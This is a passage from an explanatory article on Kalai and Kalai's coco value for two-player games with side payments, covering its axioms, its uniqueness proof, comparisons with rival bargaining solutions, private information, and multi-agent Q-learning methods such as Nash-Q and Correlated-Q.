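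An option can change the payment even if nobody uses it. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a manufacturer can make an item for 10 and a distributor can sell it for 30. Neither can earn anything without the other, so they divide the gain of 20 equally. Now suppose the manufacturer could instead sell to an outside buyer for 16, a profit of 6. The team optimum is still 20, because the distributor can sell the item for more. But the manufacturer can now finish 6 ahead in the hypothetical contest, so her relative advantage is half of that, or 3, and the coco values become 13 and 7. Each extra dollar the outside buyer offers moves another 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer. Once the offer reaches 30, the distributor gets nothing, because the manufacturer can earn the full 20 alone.

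The competitive part subtracts one player's payoff from the other's, which makes sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit. Transferable utility provides that unit. If vendor 2's profits were in another currency, the vendors would have to convert them first, and the exchange rate would affect the relative advantage.

### Computing the value

Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, so it is easy to compute even for large games. The team optimum is the largest sum of the two payoffs in any cell.

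The relative advantage takes more work, because player 1's best strategy in the competitive part may be mixed. Write D for the table (A − B)/2, and let pᵢ be the probability with which she plays row i. She wants the largest number w that she can guarantee, so the problem is to choose the probabilities and w to

maximise w, subject to

p₁D₁ⱼ + p₂D₂ⱼ + … + pₘDₘⱼ ≥ w for every column j,

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1, and no pᵢ negative.

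Checking each column separately is enough, because if player 2 mixes columns, player 1's payoff is an average of her payoffs against those columns and can't be lower than the worst of them. The unknowns are never multiplied together, so the problem is a linear program. The number of unknowns and constraints grows in proportion to the number of actions, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

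For the vendors, let p be the probability that vendor 1 goes to the airport. The constraints are 10 − 20p ≥ w if vendor 2 goes to the airport, and −25 − 55p ≥ w if vendor 2 goes to the beach. The beach constraint is always tighter. It allows the highest w when p = 0, so vendor 1 always goes to the beach and w = −25, as before.

The coco value is unique because a zero-sum game has only one minimax value, even when it has several optimal strategies. It can also be computed in polynomial time. By contrast, a game may have several Nash equilibria, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds one in every game.

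### Nash, Raiffa and Selten

Game theorists arrived at the same division long before Kalai and Kalai named it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution for two-person games both from axioms and from a model of how the players negotiate. The version he published in 1953 extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations where the players can threaten each other.

Each player first chooses a threat, a strategy (possibly mixed) that the player commits to use if the negotiations fail. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, t₁ and t₂. The players then agree on the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise the product of their gains, (u₁ − t₁)(u₂ − t₂). Nash had already proposed this rule for bargaining with a fixed disagreement point.

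Side payments simplify this a great deal. If s is the team optimum, the players can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to s, so their gains add up to s − t₁ − t₂ however they divide them. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each player therefore gains (s − t₁ − t₂)/2, and the final payoffs are

u₁ = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2,

u₂ = s/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2.

Since s doesn't depend on the threats, player 1 chooses her threat to make (t₁ − t₂)/2 as large as possible, and player 2 chooses his to make it as small as possible. They are playing the zero-sum game with payoffs (A − B)/2, which is the competitive part of the original game. When (t₁ − t₂)/2 equals the minimax value of this game, u₁ and u₂ are the coco values.

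Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, and if both do so, they earn 50 and 100. A deal adds 240 − 150 = 90, and each vendor gets half, which again gives 95 and 145. In this game, the best threats are also the equilibrium strategies, but in other games a player's most effective threat may be something the player would never do without a negotiation to influence.

Howard Raiffa's theory, also from 1953, uses an arbiter instead of a bargain. As Kalai and Kalai describe it, the arbiter considers hypothetical strategies for the two players and then improves the result until it can't be improved for both players. One of Raiffa's procedures averages the two players' most ambitious demands. Player 1 would like to keep s − t₂, which is everything above player 2's disagreement payoff, while player 2 would leave her only t₁. The average of these two amounts is (s + t₁ − t₂)/2, which is also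 player 1's payoff in Nash's solution.

These rules agree because, when players can make side payments, the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line along which one player loses exactly what the other gains. The players' possible gains are therefore symmetric from any disagreement point, so any efficient rule that treats them alike must give them equal gains. Without side payments, the line may be curved or asymmetric, and rules that agreed before can disagree, as the theories of Nash and Raiffa do.

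In his 1960 dissertation, Reinhard Selten used axioms to identify a value for two-player games with side payments. He studied games in extensive form, which describe the order of moves as a branching tree. Kalai and Kalai found that his value coincides with theirs when the players have no private information, and they describe their own axioms as simpler but similar in spirit.

The agreement between Nash and Raiffa supports the coco value less than it seems to, because once side payments are possible, any even-handed rule based on threats would divide the gains the same way. Selten's result adds more support, since he didn't start from a rule for dividing gains over a disagreement point.

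Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit Lloyd Shapley with noticing that Nash's solution takes such a simple form when players can transfer payoffs, and say that Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently. They use this game to show what threats contribute:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The row player has an advantage, although the players look evenly matched in two respects: the most that either can guarantee is an average of 0, and the best total, 3, is available both as 2 and 1 and as 1 and 2. If she plays Top, she finishes 1 ahead of the column player whatever he does. Her relative advantage is half of that lead, or 0.5, so the coco values are 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for her and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for him.

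A player's coco value is never less than the payoff she can guarantee on her own. Suppose player 1 refuses a deal, and player 2 responds with his minimax strategy from the competitive part. Her payoff is still the sum of the two parts. The team part is at most half the team optimum, and the competitive part is at most her relative advantage, so she gets at most her coco value. The payoff she can guarantee against every strategy therefore can't exceed her coco value. The vendors could guarantee themselves 50 and 100, compared with coco values of 95 and 145. However, in some games a player's coco value is lower than her equilibrium payoff.

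### Five axioms

Nash's negotiation story depends on the players' committing to threats, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. Kalai and Kalai's axioms provide a separate argument. They imagine an arbitrator who wants a rule that assigns a pair of payoffs, called a value, to every two-player game with side payments. For games in which both players know all the payoffs, five axioms are enough to determine the rule:

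1. Pareto efficiency: the two players' values add up to the team optimum.
2. Shift invariance: adding a constant to one player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value and leaves the other player's value unchanged.
3. Monotonicity in actions: taking an action away from a player can't raise that player's value.
4. Payoff dominance: if one player gets more than the other in every cell, that player's value is at least as large as the other's.
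5. Invariance to redundant strategies: if an action always gives both players the same payoffs as some mixture of the same player's other actions, removing it changes neither player's value.

Games with private information need a sixth axiom, under which giving a player less information can't raise that player's value.

Efficiency and shift invariance are fairly uncontroversial when payoffs are in money. If the city paid vendor 1 an extra $10 a day wherever the two vendors went, vendor 1 would keep the whole $10 under shift invariance. Invariance to redundant strategies is also a mild requirement, because a player who can randomise gains nothing from an extra action that only duplicates a mixture of their existing actions.

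Monotonicity in actions is more demanding, and Nash equilibrium doesn't satisfy it. Kalai and Kalai defend it with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both water it or neither does, they both get 0. The coco value is 3 each, so whoever waters the lawn receives a payment of 2. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would still rather water the lawn and get 1 than leave it and get 0, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could refuse to pay and get 5. If the arbitrator allowed that, each neighbour would want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. Under the coco value, both still get 3 after the sprinkler breaks.

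Payoff dominance limits what a player can gain from threats that would hurt her more than they hurt the other player. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which only player 1 has a choice. In both, playing Up gives each player 2. In the first game, Down still gives her 2 but leaves player 2 with 0, so she can take away his 2 without losing anything herself. The coco value gives her 3 and him 1. In the second game, Down also leaves him with 0, but it leaves her much worse off, say with −10. Carrying out the threat would now put her behind him, so she has no relative advantage, and the coco value gives each player 2.

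A popular alternative method gives each player the amount that player could guarantee alone, plus half of what is left. In both games, player 1 can guarantee 2 and player 2 can guarantee only 0, so this method assigns them 3 and 1. It accounts for how low player 1 can push player 2's payoff, but not for how much doing so would reduce her own. In the second game, she gets no more than he does in either cell, so payoff dominance (with shift invariance, to deal with the tie at 2 each) rules out a higher value for her than for him.

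### Why only one value satisfies the axioms

The coco value satisfies all five axioms. The players' relative advantages cancel, so their values add up to the team optimum. If player 1's payoffs all rise by c, half the team optimum and her relative advantage each rise by c/2, so her value rises by c. Player 2's relative advantage falls by c/2, so player 2's value stays the same. An extra action for player 1 can't lower the team optimum or the amount she can guarantee in the competitive part, so it can't lower her value. If she gets more than player 2 in every cell, her relative advantage is positive, so her value is higher than player 2's. A redundant action adds nothing to the competitive part because players can already mix there. It doesn't change the team optimum either, because its totals are averages of totals that were already available.

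The harder part is to show that no other value satisfies them. Take any value that does, and call it v. Kalai and Kalai begin by subtracting each player's coco value from all of that player's payoffs. Shift invariance means that v falls by the same amounts, so it is enough to prove that v gives both players 0 in the new game. For the vendors, subtracting 95 and 145 leaves this:

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
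|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | −75, −105 | −55, 55 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 5, −65 | −45, −45 |

The team optimum and the minimax value of the competitive part are now both 0. Efficiency implies that the two players' values under v add up to 0. If neither value is negative, both must be 0, so the proof only has to rule out negative values.

Because the competitive part has a minimax value of 0, player 1 has a strategy that gives her, on average, at least as much as player 2 gets, whatever he does. For vendor 1, this strategy is the beach, where either she gets 5 and vendor 2 gets −65, or both get −45. We would like to remove all her other strategies, since doing so can't raise her value, and then use payoff dominance to show that her value is at least as large as his.

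But the best total may depend on one of the strategies she loses. If vendor 1 has to go to the beach, the best total falls from 0 to −60. We could then conclude only that she gets at least half of that, −30, or 65 in the original game, instead of 95.

Kalai and Kalai solve this by first giving player 2 an extra action that pays both players 0 whatever player 1 does:

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach | Vendor 2's extra action |
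|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | −75, −105 | −55, 55 | 0, 0 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 5, −65 | −45, −45 | 0, 0 |

The rest of the proof follows in five steps.

1. The extra action leaves the team optimum at 0. By monotonicity, it can't lower player 2's value. The values still add up to 0, so it can't raise player 1's value.
2. Add player 1's chosen strategy to the table as an action of its own. If it is a mixture of her other actions, it is redundant and changes neither value. Now remove all her other actions. By monotonicity, this can't raise her value either.
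3. The team optimum is still 0, because player 2 can choose the extra action and no other cell has a total above 0. So the values in this smaller game also add up to 0.
4. In every remaining cell, player 1 gets at least as much as player 2. Payoff dominance applies only if she gets strictly more, so add a small amount ε to all her payoffs. By shift invariance, her value rises by ε, and by payoff dominance it is then at least as large as player 2's. Since this holds however small ε is, her value must have been at least as large as his before the increase.
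5. Two numbers that add up to 0 can't both be negative, so the larger is at least 0. Player 1's value in the smaller game is therefore at least 0. None of the changes could have raised it, so it was also at least 0 before them.

By the same argument with the players' roles exchanged, player 2's value is at least 0. In the original vendor game, v must therefore give vendor 1 at least 95 and vendor 2 at least 145. These minimums add up to the whole 240, so v must equal the coco value.

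Kohlberg and Neyman reach the same two-player value from a different set of axioms. One axiom requires that both players receive the same amount when neither can guarantee finishing ahead of the other. Their axioms also work for larger groups, but *On the difficulty of extending the coco value to games* (2019) shows that Kalai and Kalai's five axioms become inconsistent with more than two players if one adds a mild condition about dummy players.

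With two players, the case for the coco value depends heavily on payoff dominance, the only one of the five axioms that compares one player's payoffs with the other's. Kalai and Kalai point out that many other values satisfy the remaining four (efficiency, shift invariance, monotonicity and invariance to redundant strategies). For example, an arbitrator could calculate the coco value and then always move a fixed sum from player 1 to player 2, or use the method based on what each player could guarantee alone. Someone who rejects payoff dominance therefore has no reason from the other axioms to prefer the vendors' payment of 55 to a payment of 50 or 60.

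## Is the coco division fair, and does it survive private information?

The coco value depends on a hypothetical contest, and winning that contest may require a player to do something she wouldn't do in reality. Suppose player 1 alone has a choice between peace, which gives both players 4, and harm, which gives her 3 and player 2 −3. Left to herself, she chooses peace because it gives her more. Peace also has the larger total, so the players reach the best outcome without a payment.

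The coco value still requires player 2 to pay player 1 for choosing peace, even though player 1 would have chosen it anyway. The best total is 8, and half of it is 4. Harm would put player 1 ahead by 6, and half of that lead, 3, is her relative advantage. The coco values are therefore 4 + 3 = 7 for player 1 and 4 − 3 = 1 for player 2, so player 2 pays 3.

### Paying for a threat

Player 2 has a good reason to refuse to pay. If he refuses, player 1 still gets 4 from peace and only 3 from carrying out the threat, so he can foresee that she will choose peace. He would get 4 in equilibrium but gets 1 under the coco value. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, acknowledge that a player's coco value can be lower than her equilibrium payoff.

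The payment also gives people a reason to acquire the means of harming others. If player 1 couldn't choose harm, the coco value would be 4 for each player. She would therefore pay up to 3 to gain that option, even though she would never use it, and player 2 would pay up to 3 to have it removed.

Nash would answer that player 1 can commit to her threat, since in his model each player commits to a threat before they negotiate. If she has committed to harm, the players get 3 and −3 without a deal, so a deal adds 8 to their total. Each gains half of that, so they end up with 7 and 1. If she can't commit, they get 4 each without a deal, so a deal adds nothing and nobody pays.

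If she can commit, though, he may be able to as well. In Kalai and Kalai's example of a shared lawn, one neighbour's sprinkler is broken and the coco value is 3 each. He could make himself unreachable, so that the other neighbour waters the lawn for nothing and he gets 5 to her 1. But she could leave first, after publicly giving her gardener an irrevocable instruction to water the lawn only if her neighbour pays 4, and then she would get 5 to his 1. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator has to balance such competing commitments.

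In the harm game, player 2 would keep his 4 if he could first put himself out of player 1's reach. If player 1 could instead commit first to harming him unless he paid her almost 7, she would end up with almost 11 and he with almost −3. The coco value lies between these two outcomes.

Kalai and Kalai also concede that the coco value may be unnatural in some contexts. If the neighbour with the working sprinkler owned the lawn and the other only enjoyed looking at it, it might seem unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering it. The fair division can therefore differ between games with the same payoffs, depending on who has a right to what. Many people would say that player 1 has no right to harm player 2, but a payoff table doesn't include such rights.

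### Why the axioms require the payment

An arbitrator who accepts the five axioms has to award 7 and 1. To see why, suppose player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and him a payoff of 1 whatever she does:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Peace** | 4, 4 | 7, 1 |
| **Harm** | 3, −3 | 7, 1 |

If player 1 could only choose harm, player 2 would concede voluntarily, and a division of 7 for her and 1 for him would be hard to dispute. If she can also choose peace, he can safely wait, and without an arbitrator both get 4. Having the peaceful option leaves her 3 worse off. If an arbitrator let that result stand, she would want to destroy the option, just as the neighbours would want to break their sprinklers.

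Monotonicity in actions rules this out, so her value in the full table must be at least 7. Removing player 2's option to concede leaves the original harm game. By monotonicity, this can't raise his value, and the best total is still 8, so it can't lower hers.

Someone who thinks 4 each is the right answer will probably reject monotonicity in actions. This axiom stops players from gaining by destroying their own useful options, but together with the other axioms, it also rewards player 1 for having a harmful option.

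The coco value gives Player 2 a payoff of 1, but he can guarantee himself only −3 because Player 1 makes the only choice. Whether he accepts arbitration depends on what he expects her to do if he refuses.

Kalai and Kalai describe a voluntary procedure. Both players simultaneously say whether they accept arbitration, and each seals in an envelope the action they will take if either refuses. If both accept, they choose the joint action with the highest total payoff, split that total equally, and then adjust the split by half the difference between the payoffs that the sealed actions would have produced.

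The harm game has an equilibrium in which both players accept and player 1 seals harm. She gets 7 instead of the 4 she would get by sealing peace, and player 2 accepts because refusing would leave him with −3. The game also has an equilibrium in which both refuse, she seals peace, and each gets 4. The players may settle on either one, and Kalai and Kalai suggest that the players' sense of fairness could determine which.

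### Two rival divisions

One alternative is the method mentioned earlier that gives each player the amount that player can guarantee alone, plus half of what is left. Robert Aumann used a version of this approach in 1961, and Carpente and co-authors gave axioms for it in 2005 and 2006. With V as the best total and V₁ and V₂ as the two guarantees, player 1 gets

V/2 + (V₁ − V₂)/2.

This makes the result in the harm game slightly more extreme. Player 1 can guarantee 4 and player 2 can guarantee −3, so they get 7.5 and 0.5. As before, this method ignores what the threat would cost her, so it moves further from the coco value as harm becomes more costly:

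| Payoffs from harm | Coco value | Carpente and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −3 | 7, 1 | 7.5, 0.5 |
| 1, −3 | 6, 2 | 7.5, 0.5 |
| −3, −3 | 4, 4 | 7.5, 0.5 |
| −10, −3 | 4, 4 | 7.5, 0.5 |

Under the coco value, player 1 therefore gains nothing from a threat that would lower her own payoff at least as much as player 2's. She still gains from a threat that would lower her payoff less than player 2's, even when she would rather not carry it out.

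An arbitrator could also replace the equal split. Kalai and Kalai describe a family of values that give player 1 a share α of the best total and then adjust for strategic strength. In the harm game, player 1 gets 8α plus the larger of 4 − 8α and 3, which comes to the usual 7 when shares are equal. Lowering her payoff to 4 would require an α of one eighth or less, and any α other than one half violates payoff dominance.

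Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, instead try to predict when people will cooperate, including in games without side payments. In one of their examples, the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim between $2 and $100 for identical luggage that an airline damaged. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, but when researchers asked 51 members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 submitted claims of $90 or more.

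For a two-player game, Rong and Halpern first calculate the most each player could get from any strategy if the other made a best reply. A perfect cooperative equilibrium gives both players at least these amounts. If there is none, or more than one, Rong and Halpern choose the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' margins over these amounts, even if that margin is negative.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting is always the best reply, so the most either player could get is 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player a margin of 2, and no other outcome gives both as much. In the harm game, both amounts are 4, and the solution is peace without payment.

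In the centipede game, players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. In a short version, player 1 can stop, and both players get 1, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives player 1 0 and player 2 3, or pass, which gives both 2. Player 2 would stop, so in equilibrium player 1 stops immediately. Neither player has a relative advantage, so the coco value is 2 each, which they can reach through a binding agreement to pass.

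The cooperative equilibrium is different, with payoffs that add up to 3.5 instead of 4. The most player 1 can get against a best reply is 1. Player 2 can get 2.5 by passing half the time, because player 1's average payoff from passing is then 1, just enough to make her willing to pass. Both players get these amounts only if player 1 passes and player 2 passes half the time.

Now suppose each player can also propose a deal with payments and name an action to take if the other doesn't accept it. A player can then ask for the best total minus what the other player can guarantee. In the centipede game, the best total is 4 and each player can guarantee 1, so each could ask for 4 − 1 = 3. They can't both have 3, so under the rule both fall short by the same amount and each gets 2, as under the coco value.

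With deals of this kind, the players in the harm game get 7.5 and 0.5. In general, Rong and Halpern's rule gives the same division as Carpente and co-authors' formula. The cooperative equilibrium therefore avoids rewarding the threat only when players can't propose payments. Rong and Halpern report that in games with side payments, their solution and the coco value have similar formulas, and the axioms for the two differ in only one place.

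### Coco values and equilibrium payoffs

Shiran Rachmilevitch studied when coco values coincide with Nash equilibrium payoffs, particularly in zero-sum games and games of common interest. In a zero-sum game, the two always coincide because both equal the minimax value. In a game where the players have identical payoffs, the coco value is the best equilibrium payoff, but the game may also have worse equilibria. For example, in the earlier game of choosing A or B, the coco value gives each player 2, but there is also an equilibrium in which both choose B and get 1 each.

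In other games, a player's coco value may be above or below the equilibrium payoff. Both vendors in the original example do better under the coco value than in equilibrium, but in the harm game only player 1 does. The two coco values add up to the highest possible total payoff, so they can't both be lower than the payoffs in the same equilibrium. An arbitrator who wanted to guarantee both players at least their equilibrium payoffs would need another rule, and would also have to choose an equilibrium if the game had several.

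### When a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone

With transferable utility, players care only about their average payoff in money. Risk-averse players also care how much their payoff varies. Suppose two partners earn nothing separately, but together earn either 0 or 200 with equal probability. The coco value splits the total equally, so each gets 0 or 100.

Suppose also that player 2 cares only about averages, but player 1 values an amount x at √x. Her share is then worth (√0 + √100)/2 = 5 to her, the same as a certain 25. If player 2 instead paid her a certain 40 and kept whatever the venture earned, she would be better off and his average would rise from 50 to 60, so the best agreement has to allocate the risk as well as the money.

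Any certain payment between 25 and 50 would improve on the equal split for both players, and bargaining rules that agreed under transferable utility now give different amounts. Nash's rule maximises √x · (100 − x), where x is her payment, so she gets about 33. A rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible utility, so she gets about 38. Kalai and Kalai expect that any extension of the coco value to such cases would require choosing between competing axioms.

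*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) gives one reason to favour Nash's rule. It applies a similar decomposition to bargaining problems and proves that Nash's rule is the only solution that both satisfies an axiom based on this decomposition and does not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility.

### Adding private information

So far, both players have known all the payoffs. In a Bayesian game, chance first selects the state of the world, each player receives a private signal about it, and then they choose their actions. Both players know the probabilities. Kalai and Kalai define player i's coco value in such a game as

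½ max E[u₁(c(y)) + u₂(c(y))] + minimaxᵢ,

where y is the pair of signals, c is a rule that selects a joint action for each pair, E is the average over states and signals, and the maximum is over all such rules. The last term is the player's relative advantage, as before. The players pool their information in the team part but keep it private in the competitive part.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, the two hot-dog vendors now face uncertain weather. The airport always has 40 customers. The beach has 200 if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, with equal probability. Only vendor 1 knows the weather. As before, vendor 1 makes $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2. The competitive part shows vendor 1's payoff.

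| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits if sunny | Competitive part if sunny | Profits if cloudy | Competitive part if cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20, 40 | −10 | 20, 40 | −10 |
| Airport | Beach | 40, 400 | −180 | 40, 0 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 200, 80 | 60 | 0, 80 | −40 |
| Beach | Beach | 100, 200 | −50 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If they pool their information, vendor 2 goes to the beach when it is sunny and to the airport when it is cloudy, and vendor 1 takes the other place. The average total is (440 + 80)/2 = 260. In the competitive part, vendor 1 does better at the beach when it is sunny and at the airport when it is cloudy, while vendor 2 has to make the same choice in both cases. If he chose the airport, vendor 1 would average 25. If he chose the beach, she would average −15, so he chooses the beach. The coco values are 130 − 15 = 115 for vendor 1 and 130 + 15 = 145 for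 vendor 2.

Kalai and Kalai repeat the calculation for each combination of informed and uninformed vendors:

| | Vendor 2 uninformed | Vendor 2 informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 uninformed** | 95, 145 | 85, 175 |
| **Vendor 1 informed** | 115, 145 | 100, 160 |

When only vendor 1 learns the weather, the total rises by 20 to 260, and she gets the whole increase. If vendor 2 then learns it too, the total stays at 260, but his share rises by 15 and hers falls by the same amount. He would therefore pay up to 15 for a forecast that the pair doesn't need. As with the harmful option, a player can gain under the coco value by acquiring something that adds nothing to the total.

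The uniqueness proof uses the sixth axiom, monotonicity in information (less information can't raise a player's value), to remove player 1's signal. The proof limits her to a single strategy that, on average, gives her at least as much as player 2. If she still had a signal, the players could use it to coordinate in a way that gave him more than her, and payoff dominance wouldn't apply. The axiom ensures that removing the signal doesn't raise her value.

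Kohlberg and Neyman obtain the same value for two-player Bayesian games from their own axioms. The natural extension of Selten's value to private information differs from this one, and Kalai and Kalai note that it doesn't always maximise the expected total.

### Getting the players to tell the truth

The value assumes that the vendors share their information, so an arbitrator needs to make honesty worthwhile. If the vendors sign an agreement before either learns anything about the weather, a partnership like the one described earlier, with vendor 1 paying a fixed 15, is enough. Lying about the weather could only reduce the profits they share. The arbitrator only needs to observe what the vendors earn.

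This arrangement may fail if vendor 1 already knows the weather when she decides whether to sign. On a cloudy day, she would get half of 80, minus 15, which is 25. If she refused and vendor 2 went to the beach, as in the competitive part, she could earn 40 at the airport.

Kalai and Kalai solve this by having each player's sealed envelope report a signal as well as the action to take if either player refuses their voluntary procedure. If both accept, they use the reported signals to choose their joint action. After play, everyone learns the true state, and the adjustment depends on what the sealed actions would have earned in that state. In the vendor example, Vendor 2's sealed action is to go to the beach, while Vendor 1's is to go to the beach if it is sunny and the airport if it is cloudy. Vendor 1 then gets 220 − 50 = 170 when it is sunny and 40 + 20 = 60 when it is cloudy, which again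 averages 115. On a cloudy day, she would earn only 40 by refusing.

Her report affects only the profits they share, and her sealed action affects only the adjustment. She can therefore report honestly without weakening her position in the adjustment. But the adjustment depends on actions that nobody took, so the arbitrator needs to know the whole payoff table for the true state. This is easy for the vendors, because the agreement sends one vendor to each place and their sales reveal the demand at both.

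Even then, only the average value is unique. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, player 1 chooses between an action that gives both players 0 and one that gives 2 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each player is equally likely to get the 2, and only player 2 knows who will. The coco value gives each player 1 on average. But when player 1 is the one who would get the 2, the payoffs could be 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, depending on which of her equally good threats player 1 uses. A player who already has private information may therefore be unable to tell exactly what the coco value would give them.

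Some players can measure their relative strength directly. Kalai and Kalai imagine two wrestlers competing for a $1,000 prize, who could earn another $500 between them by choreographing a good show. If a wrestler would win a real fight with probability p, his coco value is 1,000p + 250 dollars. If the wrestlers disagree about p, they can hold a private match before the show and agree that the winner will get $1,250 and the loser $250. Each wrestler's expected payment equals his coco value, and nobody has to estimate p.

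This works less well for risk-averse wrestlers. If they are evenly matched and each wrestler's utility is the square root of the money received, the private match is worth as much to each as a guaranteed $655. They could have agreed to take $750 each instead.

### When nobody can check

Suppose a manufacturer knows her cost and a distributor knows what he can sell the item for, but neither knows the other's figure. They trade at a price halfway between the cost she states and the return he states. If her cost is 10, his return is 30, and both are honest, the price is 20 and each gains 10. By claiming a cost of 24, she could raise the price to 27 and gain 17. But if his return were 20, the same claim would prevent a trade worth 10.

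Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the price rule doesn't solve this problem in general. If both sides can walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the return exceeds the cost. The coco value always requires the players to achieve the highest possible combined payoff, so it faces the same limit.

Kalai and Kalai's procedure avoids the limit by assuming that both figures become known after the trade. Either player can block a trade by naming an impossible price, so neither has a relative advantage, and they can split the actual profit equally. Kalai and Kalai point out that accountants often struggle to establish such figures even in real partnerships. The assumption is reasonable for weather or published market prices, but it excludes hidden effort and private satisfaction, such as the pleasure a buyer gets from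 a painting.

Roger Myerson had already proposed a solution in 1984 that doesn't need this assumption. It allows only agreements under which nobody gains by lying. A player's type is what they privately know, such as whether their cost is high or low. Myerson's solution replaces each player's payoff with a "virtual utility", which exaggerates the difference between the payoff of the player's actual type and the payoffs of other types that would be tempted to imitate it. For two players with side payments, each player's share of the virtual total follows the coco value's pattern of half the best total plus half the difference between the payoffs from the players' threats.

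Kalai and Kalai suspected a close relationship between the coco value and Myerson's solution. Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, confirmed it for two players whose types everyone can verify when they carry out the agreement. Lying is then not a concern, and each player's expected payoff before anyone learns their type is the same under both solutions. When types can't be verified, Salamanca treats Myerson's solution as the appropriate generalisation, because the coco value does not account for the players' incentives to lie and may assign payoffs that no honest agreement can deliver.

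## How do side payments work in a game that unfolds over time?

Players need a payoff table to calculate a coco value. In a stochastic game, each payoff in that table includes a continuation value, which depends on the players' later actions and side payments. The players therefore need to know the value of every later state before they can settle a payment in the current one. The game may also return to the same state, so a state's value can depend on itself.

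A single decision-maker faces the same circularity, and there is a standard way to deal with it. Write Q(x, a) for the value of taking action a in state x, and V(x) for the value of being in state x. Then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x, a, x′) V(x′),

V(x) = maxₐ Q(x, a),

where r is the immediate reward, P(x, a, x′) is the probability that the next state is x′, and the sum is over all possible next states. Value iteration starts from any guess for V and applies the two equations repeatedly. Q-learning gets the same result from experience, without knowing the probabilities. After each step, it moves the estimated value of the latest action part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

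With several players, each player has an action value for every joint action, so the action values in a state form a payoff table. The method then replaces the maximum with a rule that turns this table into one number per player. For a two-player zero-sum game, the obvious rule is the minimax value. Shapley proved in 1953 that the resulting equations have exactly one solution. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, add that both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Michael Littman's 1994 Minimax-Q algorithm learns these values. For general-sum games, researchers first tried using the players' payoffs in an equilibrium of the table.

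### When a state has several equilibria

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) presents Nash-Q, an algorithm in which a learner keeps a table of estimated values for the joint actions in each state. To update these estimates, the learner assumes that the players will play a Nash equilibrium of the next state's table. But a table may have several equilibria that are worth different amounts to the players.

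Suppose two players want to get through a doorway that is wide enough for only one of them. In each period, both choose to go or wait, and a player who gets through earns 10. If they make the same choice, neither gets through and they face each other again in the next period. If only one goes, the other can follow in the next period, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 when γ = 0.9. In one equilibrium, player 1 always goes first, and the values are 10 for player 1 and 9 for player 2. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each player goes with a probability of about 0.64 in each period until one gets through, and the value is about 8.5 for each.

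Nash-Q has to pick one of these equilibria before it can compute the value of any action that leads to the doorway. Suppose player 1 is one period away. Walking to the doorway is worth 9 to her if she will go first and 8.1 if she will go second. If she could take another route worth 8.5, her best choice now would depend on which equilibrium the players will play later. If each player's learner picks the equilibrium its own player prefers, both players will go and collide every time.

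Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges if the payoff tables that arise during learning satisfy certain restrictions. They also tested it in two games in which two players move around a small grid. The tables violated the restrictions in both games. Nash-Q still converged consistently in the first game, where the equilibrium action values are unique, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three sets of equilibrium action values. Even so, players in both games were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with ordinary single-agent Q-learning.

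Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's Correlated-Q, also from 2003, uses correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player their part in it, and no player can gain by disobeying. At the doorway, for example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who goes first, which gives each player 9.5 on average. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but there are usually even more of them, so Correlated-Q needs a selection rule. The utilitarian version picks one with the largest total payoff, and the egalitarian version picks one that is best for the worse-off player.

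A selection rule settles which equilibrium to use, but it can turn small errors in the estimated values into large ones. Suppose a state has two equilibria, one worth 3 and 1 to the players and the other worth 1 and 3.01. The utilitarian rule picks the second (ignoring mixtures of the two). If the estimate of 3.01 falls to 2.99, the rule switches to the first, and each player's value changes by about 2. A selection rule also can't pick an efficient equilibrium when none exists, as in the Sacrifice game.

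### A game that action values cannot solve

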